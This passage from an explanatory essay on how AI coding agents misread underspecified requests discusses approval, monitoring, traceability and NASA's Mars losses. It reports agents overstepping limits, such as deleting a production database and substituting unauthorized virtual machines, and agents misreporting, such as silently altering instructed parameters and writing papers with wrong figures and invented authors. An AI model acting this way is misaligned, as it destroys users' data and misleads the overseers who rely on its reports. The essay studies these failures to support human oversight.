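It is less clear whether the agent also misread the request. Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case of an underspecified instruction, because the instruction did not enforce the limit to staging. But if the agent's explanation is right, the agent meant to stay within staging and was wrong about what the command would affect. Railway's account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) suggests that the agent's interpretation of the task drifted until deletion seemed reasonable. If so, the agent misread how much the request allowed it to do. Crane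 doesn't quote the original request, and a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action.

A case in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows both errors more clearly. A user identified three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server) and authorized their deletion. When GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. The user's precise instructions did not prevent the agent from substituting its own targets.

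### Before and after an action

These cases suggest a procedure for any action where a mistake would be serious. Suppose the late-fee program charged one customer too early, and its owner wants an agent to remove that fee from the live accounts.

1. Name the exact object and say what to do if it is missing. "Remove the $20 late fee from invoice 1041, and stop if you can't find it" is safer than "remove the wrong late fee".
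2. Have the agent list every change before making any. The list should give the system, the object, its old and new values, and any side effects, such as an email to the customer.
3. Compare the list with what you want, and require approval for each step that nobody can undo.
4. Record the state of the system, let the agent act, and compare the new state with the list.

| Record | Before | Approved change | After |
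|---|---|---|---|
| Late fee on invoice 1041 | $20 | Remove | $0 |
| Late fee on invoice 1017 | $20 | None | $0 |
| Emails sent to customers | 0 | None | 2 |

The owner approved only the first change. The other two are overreach, and the report "removed the late fee from invoice 1041" would be true but omit both.

Only the third step can catch a misreading. If the agent's list names invoice 1017 by mistake and the owner approves it, the agent will remove that fee and the final comparison will show no error. UnderSpecBench avoids this problem because the researchers already knew which object was right.

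Unrequested changes are common enough to justify comparing whole systems before and after an agent works on them. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for files. In 24% of runs on tasks that involved deleting a file or moving a function between files, GPT-5, running in an agent called smolagents, deleted files it should have kept. Some differences are harmless, though. Running a program can create temporary files or alter text files, so the researchers filtered out the temporary files and inspected the altered text files by hand. If staff are using the accounts at the same time as the agent, the owner will have to separate their changes from the agent's.

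A comparison also covers only what somebody recorded. At PocketOS, comparing only the staging environment would have missed the loss of the production database. A comparison can't show what an agent has read, either. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of overeager behaviour, includes a request to move an old database to a new format. All four agents tested exposed production passwords during this task, though the finished database could look perfect. To catch such cases, Qu and colleagues also logged the agents' commands and file accesses.

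Written rules are not enough to enforce any of this. PocketOS's agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane argues that the limits have to be in the access tokens and the systems that carry out the commands. According to his post, Railway's tokens could not be restricted to one environment. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but admits that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

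Making an action reversible reduces the need to approve it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the company now keeps volumes for 48 hours after a deletion command like the one PocketOS's agent sent. Krentsel and colleagues recommend limiting an agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer its questions.

### Approval fatigue

Approval works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many commands stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

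Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to support making the classifier the default for many users.

Asking people to approve fewer commands would therefore help, but not enough, because even at the start of a session they let through about five in six dangerous commands. A classifier can take over much of the reviewing, but it can't determine which of two old branches the owner meant if the request doesn't specify one.

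The form of the request may matter more. Hyrax notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests, and infers that people read plans carefully and approve commands by reflex. Plans may also contain more to disagree with. Still, an owner can judge a short list of changes, but often can't judge a raw command. PocketOS's agent identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Crane would have learned little from a request to approve that command, but "permanently delete the volume that holds all live bookings" would have been hard to miss.

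### Misreadings that appear only in use

Approving actions one by one doesn't help with a program that runs by itself for months. If nobody noticed that the late-fee program counts from the issue date, its effects on real invoices may be the first sign. Krentsel and colleagues recommend exposing new software to the world in stages:

1. Run it on past records or in a simulation.
2. Run it alongside the live system on current data, without letting it affect anyone. Engineers call this a shadow deployment.
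3. Release it to a small group of users.
4. Extend it to everyone gradually, with automatic checks and a tested way to go back.

The first stage suits the late fee well. The owner can run the program on last year's invoices without sending any bills. The old system charged no late fees, so every fee is a difference between the old system and the program. The owner can sort the fees by how overdue each invoice was. If the program counts from the issue date, the list will begin with invoices that were one day overdue. An owner who wanted to give 30 days' grace should see the problem at once.

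When a new system is supposed to behave the same way as an old one, comparing the two is an even more direct check, because any difference is suspect. But if they agree, both may still be making the same mistake.

A limited release has to include an input for which the two readings give different results. If the program starts with invoices issued on 1 March and due on 31 March, a two-week trial won't reveal any difference, because neither reading produces a fee before 1 April. The group must also be large enough to include someone who pays late. If 10% of invoices are still unpaid the day after they fall due, the chance that at least one customer gets an early fee is 41% with five customers (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% with 20.

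### Which measure moves, and when

Ordinary monitoring looks for crashes and slow responses, and a misreading causes neither. The owner needs a measure that reflects the purpose of the rule, the 30 days' grace. For the invoices issued on 1 March, the possible measures behave as follows:

| Measure | Program counts from the due date | Program counts from the issue date | When the difference appears |
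|---|---|---|---|
| Fees charged within 30 days after the due date | None | One for each unpaid invoice | 1 April |
| Income from late fees | Begins on 1 May | Begins on 1 April | 1 April |
| Complaints about fees | Few | More | When customers read their bills, perhaps in mid-April |
| Program errors | None | None | Never |

The first measure is the best because it should always be zero, so a single early fee is enough to raise an alarm. Fee income also rises the same day, but an owner could easily take the increase as a sign that the new rule is working.

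The owner should choose or at least approve the measure. Krentsel and colleagues want agents to write monitors for each important requirement and assumption, but warn that monitors based on the same documents as the program may have the same omissions. An agent that had misread the late-fee request might monitor the number of fees charged within 30 days of the issue date, which would stay at zero while customers received wrong bills.

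Complaints come from people who don't share the agent's reading, so they can reveal problems nobody thought to measure. But they are slow and incomplete. Some customers will pay $20 without checking, and others will leave without saying why. They also tend to reveal only errors that hurt the customer. If the owner had meant the issue date and the agent had counted from the due date, customers would get an extra 30 days and have no reason to object.

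### The assurance–revision loop

Krentsel and colleagues combine these practices in what they call the assurance–revision loop. It surrounds the inner loop, in which an agent revises a program until it passes fixed checks. The outer loop uses evidence from outside those checks to revise the checks themselves, and people keep authority over the important decisions. It can start before or after release, whenever evidence seriously weakens confidence in the program. For an early late fee, its five steps would be:

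1. Preserve the evidence. The owner keeps the invoice, the payment dates, the program version and the original request.
2. Decide what has to change. It could be the program, the requirements, the assumptions about the environment, the checks or a safeguard. In this case the request never gave a start date.
3. Revise it. The owner adds "30 days after the due date" to the requirements, with a test for 10 April and an alarm for early fees.
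4. Run the inner loop again, so that the agent corrects the program against the new requirements.
5. Release the program gradually, with a limit on how many people it can affect, conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover. The owner might start with a tenth of customers and stop at the first early fee.

Correcting only the program would leave the same gap in the requirements, and the next agent could fill it wrongly too. The researchers say the amount of work should depend on the risk, so a routine change may need only low-effort automatic checks. They illustrate the loop with past failures but don't test whether teams that use it have fewer failures.

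The loop's main limit is that harm may occur before anyone detects the error. Krentsel and colleagues note that automatic deployment can spread a false acceptance to many users before anyone sees the evidence. The number of people affected is roughly the rate of wrong results multiplied by the time it takes to stop them. If the business has 400 invoices falling due each month, spread evenly, and 10% are unpaid the next day, the program charges about 40 early fees a month.

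| How the owner finds out | Delay | Early fees with a full release | Early fees with a release to a tenth of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly review of complaints | 30 days | 40 | 4 |
| Weekly review of fees | 7 days | 9 | 1 |
| Daily check of fees against due dates | 1 day | 1 or 2 | Usually none |

The owner can refund a $20 fee and apologize, so a few early fees may be acceptable if they reveal the error. But some actions leave no time for detection. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for any monitor to have let Crane intervene. Only a token with narrower permissions, a required approval or a way to undo the deletion could have prevented or shortened the outage.

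## Tracing a wrong result to the decision that caused it

Suppose an alarm or a complaint shows that a customer paid a late fee on 10 April. The owner can use the three questions in the first section to identify the kind of error, but also has to find where it began and what else it affected. That usually means searching the code for a bug, whereas tracing a misreading means finding out what the agent decided, which often nobody has recorded.

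### Why a bug leads back to a line

When a program crashes, most programming languages print a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress that ends at the line where the program stopped. A failing test shows an input, an expected result and an actual result, so a programmer can rerun the input and see where the value goes wrong. If the test used to pass, the programmer can try older versions of the program until they find the change that broke it. A programmer can trace the $200 fee on 10 May to the line containing 0.2, and fixing that line corrects every future fee.

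A programmer can trace the $20 fee on 10 April in the same way, to a line that adds 30 days to the issue date. But that line does what the agent intended. The reminder letters also announce the fee for that day, the monthly statement includes it, and the tests check for it. If the owner corrects only the fee calculation, the letters will still announce it too early, and the old tests may lead an agent to undo the correction.

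Omissions leave even less evidence in the code. If nobody mentioned partly paid invoices, the program may have no line about them. A customer who has paid $600 of a $1,000 invoice gets a $20 fee because the general rule applies, and a programmer who reads that rule will see nothing wrong with it.

### Two lost spacecraft

In late 1999, NASA lost two Mars missions managed by its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Software for the first violated a written requirement, and the programmers for the second probably never received one of the requirements.

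Mars Climate Orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course, so software on the ground calculated the size of the push for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a written specification required the results in newton-seconds, but the software gave them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated each push by that factor. On 23 September the orbiter came within an estimated 57 km of Mars instead of the planned 226 km, which was too close to survive.

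Engineers found the mismatch six days later. The specification had settled which units to use, but a JPL statement from that time, *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, describes one team using English units and another using metric as if the choice had been left open. NASA did not establish whether the programmers misread the specification or never consulted it, though its investigators concluded that the programmers needed more training in its use.

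The error was easy to identify only once somebody compared the figures with the specification. The navigators had noticed in April that the figures did not fit the orbiter's path, but they tried to resolve the problem by e-mail instead of filing a formal report. Their measurements helped little, because the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line of sight from Earth. The orbiter was calculating the same pushes in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

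Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December. It sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain of the cause, but JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt that the engines shut down too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and set a flag if one sensor gave two touchdown readings in a row. Below 40 metres, the software would stop the engines if the flag was set. But unfolding the legs at about 1,500 metres could jolt a sensor into giving two false readings, and nothing cleared the flag afterwards. At 40 metres the software checked the sensors, found them working normally, and stopped the engines because the flag was still set. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The engineers corrected the software for the next lander by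 adding one line that cleared the flag before each check.

To prevent this, one sentence in the requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground. When engineers derived the software requirements, they carried over the sentences around it but left that one out. JPL concluded that the omission may have led the programmers to let early readings set the flag. The omission also meant that no test checked the rule.

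Restoring the sentence might not have been enough, because it did not mention false signals and could be read in two ways. The software waited until 40 metres to act on the sensors, but then acted on a signal from much earlier. A programmer could have thought this satisfied the rule.

A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals.

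Before the landing, a safety team of more than 50 experts had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. The fault came to light by accident when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, and the software still gave the shutdown command. The earliest presentation on the fault that JPL lists is dated eight weeks after the loss. The lack of data from the descent probably caused part of that delay, so the two investigations can't be cleanly compared to show how long each kind of error takes to trace.

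### Tracing requirements in both directions

Engineers can look for some of these gaps in advance by recording which code and tests belong to each requirement, a practice called requirements traceability. *SWE-052*, a rule in NASA's software engineering handbook, calls for links in both directions between higher-level requirements, software requirements, design, code and tests.

A forward trace starts from a requirement and looks for the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. A backward trace starts from code or a test and looks for the requirement behind it. Here is what the two would find in a late-fee program with several faults:

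| Requirement | Code | Test | What the traces find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is 2% | Fee calculation | 10 May: $20 | Nothing missing |
| The fee starts after 30 days | Start date, counted from the issue date | 10 April: $20 | Nothing missing |
| One customer's contract rules out late fees | None | None | The forward trace finds a requirement with no code |
| None | Minimum fee of $5 | $100 invoice: $5 | The backward trace finds code with no requirement |
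| None (nobody mentioned partly paid invoices) | None | None | Nothing |

Engineers use the term "gold plating" for unrequested extras like the minimum fee. *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability* treats them as a high risk, partly because testers may not know they exist. A backward trace is a good way to find rules that an agent invented.

The second row is the dangerous one because every link is present even though the program counts from the wrong date. A link shows only that somebody connected two items. NASA includes misunderstood requirements among the problems that tracing can reveal, but to find this one, a person who knows the intent has to read the requirement and the test together and ask whether the customer should owe $20 on 10 April. If the agent fills in the table itself, it will match the requirement to its own tests and report full coverage.

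In the Mars Polar Lander case, one sentence of a numbered requirement never reached the software requirements, although the other parts of that requirement did. A careful forward trace would have found the omission, but one that linked only whole numbered requirements might have missed it. Splitting requirements into single statements before linking them is therefore safer.

Tracing in either direction would have missed the false signals, because it compares written items with one another and can't find a requirement that nobody wrote. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software could withstand such signals.

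### A log of assumptions

An agent can make some of these unwritten decisions traceable by recording them as it works. An assumption log needs an entry for each important choice that the request did not settle, with the alternatives, the reason and the places that depend on it. For the late fee, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Add a 2% late fee to invoices unpaid after 30 days" |
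| Choice | Count the 30 days from the issue date |
| Alternative | Count them from the due date |
| Example | $1,000 invoice issued on 1 March, due on 31 March and unpaid on 10 April: $20 under this choice, $0 under the alternative |
| Reason | The existing report on unpaid invoices counts from the issue date |
| Places affected | Fee calculation, reminder letter, monthly statement, tests for 1 and 10 April |
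| Approved by | Nobody yet |

The owner can reject this choice in a few seconds because the example shows its effect. The stated reason also lets the owner check whether the report counts from the issue date and whether that is relevant to late fees. If no one notices the entry until a customer complains, the list of places shows what has to change along with the fee calculation.

The list may be incomplete, since the agent wrote it. One way to check is to have the agent switch to the due date in a separate copy of the program, then compare the letters, statements and fees that the two copies produce.

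Like clarifying questions, an assumption log should cover only choices that change somebody's result, because a log of every variable name would be as hard to read as the code. The more serious limit is that an agent can log only the choices it notices. Even the best method for finding clarifying questions missed most of the gaps, and an assumption log could easily miss most of them too.

### What agents disclose

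Agents also differ in whether they report the choices they do notice. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the same seven-step job. Each agent had to hide 100 simulated signals from colliding black holes in simulated detector noise, search for them and write a paper about the results.

Three details in the instructions did not match the software or the files. For example, the instructions included a command option that did not exist and numbered the signal files from 1 to 100 instead of 0 to 99. Claude Code fixed all three problems without reporting them and finished in 3.4 minutes. Codex reported each problem, corrected it and restarted that stage, finishing in 15.9 minutes. Both agents found all 100 signals. Reporting the problems matters to the next person who uses the instructions, who might not otherwise know they were wrong.

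In a second run, Inguglia asked for weaker signals, with strengths from 7 to 50 times the noise level. The search counted a signal as detected only above 8. Codex used the requested range and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 without reporting the change and found all 100.

Neither agent asked a question. Inguglia considers the instruction ambiguous because it did not explain how to treat the detection threshold, but the lower limit of 7 was explicit. The run was also meant to show how the search behaves near the threshold, so Claude Code's change removed some of the most informative cases.

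The comparison shows that agents can depart from their instructions in different ways and still produce nearly identical results. But it covers only one simple job performed twice, and Inguglia reconstructed the agents' behaviour from their logs and their own reports, so it doesn't show that one product is generally more open than the other.

### Specification satisficing

An agent may also consider a choice that meets a requirement and then settle for one that doesn't. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. For a requirement *r* in a task description *D*, their definition has three conditions:

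1. The agent considers a choice *a*⁺ that meets *r* under *D*.
2. It commits to another choice it has considered, *a*°, which does not meet *r* under *D*.
3. It accepts *a*°, because *a*° meets *r* under the agent's own premises.

The agent's reason consists of the premises that do not follow from *D*. So the agent knows about the compliant choice, but it may not regard the alternative as a violation.

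In one task, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash had to extend a Python library that converts raw data into structured records. If some fields of a record failed to convert, a new function had to repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had already converted correctly. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, but then chose to merge in all of it, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

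Wang and Zhang sorted such reasons into four types and counted them in reports that agents gave, when asked, before writing code for the 113 tasks in DeepSWE. The late-fee examples were added here for illustration.

| Type of reason | Late-fee example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | "An invoice is due on the day it is issued" | 36 | 77 |
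| The case will not arise | "Customers never pay part of an invoice" | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | "A fee within a few days of the right date will do" | 19 | 32 |
| Another requirement conflicts with it | "Bills go out monthly, so the fee can't wait" | 13 | 23 |
| Total | | 90 | 227 |

GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 tasks (54%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105 (93%). These are not failure rates, because the counts include cases in which the agent was still undecided, and nobody checked whether each choice broke the requirement. The counts also leave out choices the agents made later, while writing the code. Two AI agents labelled the reports, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements.

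The researchers' remedy, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. The agent receives a message, falsely presented as coming from the people who wrote the task, with the news that they may revise the description and a request to report where it has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and why. The idea is that an agent with no mistake to confess may still have useful advice. The agent then learns from a second message that the first did not come from those people and that the task has not changed. It lists the alternatives to each reported choice, checks them against the description and finishes the work.

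Over four runs of DeepSWE, SATISFIX raised Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, while the best of three ordinary self-review methods reached 46.2%. The cost per task rose from $0.64 to $0.90. Most of the improvement came from tasks where Luna had reported a doubtful choice, which is consistent with Wang and Zhang's explanation of why the method works. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the overall rate rose from 53.3% to 57.1%, but it fell on tasks with three or more reported choices.

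The advisory role seems to matter. Luna's success rate was 49.6% with the full method and 43.4% when the researchers asked the same question without that role, the same as with no intervention. The comparison needs repeating because it is based on single runs and a difference of about seven tasks.

An owner can try this approach without the pretence, because the owner wrote the request and can revise it, but nobody has tested this version. The owner might ask, "Where would I need to change my request to match what you plan to build?" The answers would also make good entries for the assumption log.

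### What a reasoning trace can show

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and this reasoning trace can help to explain a wrong result. How much it helps depends on what the agent wrote at the time. Three possible traces for the late fee show the difference:

- "Issue date or due date? The report on unpaid invoices uses the issue date, so I'll use that." The trace reveals the choice, the alternative and the reason.
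- "Invoices get a fee 30 days after the issue date." The trace reveals the reading but gives no sign that another was possible.
- "Next, add the fee calculation." The trace reveals neither.

A reviewer who searched for words such as "probably", "assume" or "acceptable" would have found the doubtful choice in the Python library and the forum agent's "Probably exact" about capital letters. The same search would miss the misreading in the second late-fee trace, which the owner could recognize only by noticing "issue date" in what may be hundreds of pages of reasoning. No search of the third trace would help, because the agent never considered the alternative and so wrote nothing about it.

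Such misreadings may be common, since the models' consistency in the *DevIntent* experiment suggests that they often did not see a choice. Specification satisficing, by definition, covers only cases in which the agent considered a compliant alternative. Asking agents about choices they weighed can't be expected to reveal the cases in which they didn't consider one.

Traces can also give an incomplete account of the choices they do contain. In the Python task, the agent's reasoning shows that it switched to the faulty design to keep the original error messages. When SATISFIX asked about the choice, the agent replied that the requirement was ambiguous and that merging the data was the "simplest implementation". Either account could have led a reviewer to the faulty choice, but the two together do not establish why the agent made it.

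### Why the final report is weak evidence

Like its trace, an agent's final report omits whatever the agent never considered, and it also leaves out most of the work. An agent that never considered the due date can truthfully report that it added the late fee and that all tests pass. Reports can also be false, and inaccurate ones were a frequent complaint in the real sessions Tang and colleagues studied.

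The papers from the gravitational-wave experiment show both problems. Claude Code's paper on the second run gives the signal range as 8 to 48 and suggests studying weaker signals in future work, although the instructions already included them. It gives the weakest detected signal as 9.98, but the recorded value is 9.23. According to Inguglia, Claude Code's papers also contain invented author names and a table of masses that the program never recorded. A separate Claude model wrote the text from a summary of the results, so some of these errors may have arisen then.

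Codex's paper on the same run was shorter and explained less of the physics, but its results table listed the intended strength of each signal next to the measured one, so a reader could check whether the signals covered the requested range. Claude Code's table listed only the measured strengths. When an owner asks an agent for a report, it is worth asking for the inputs and settings as well as the results, and comparing them with the original request.
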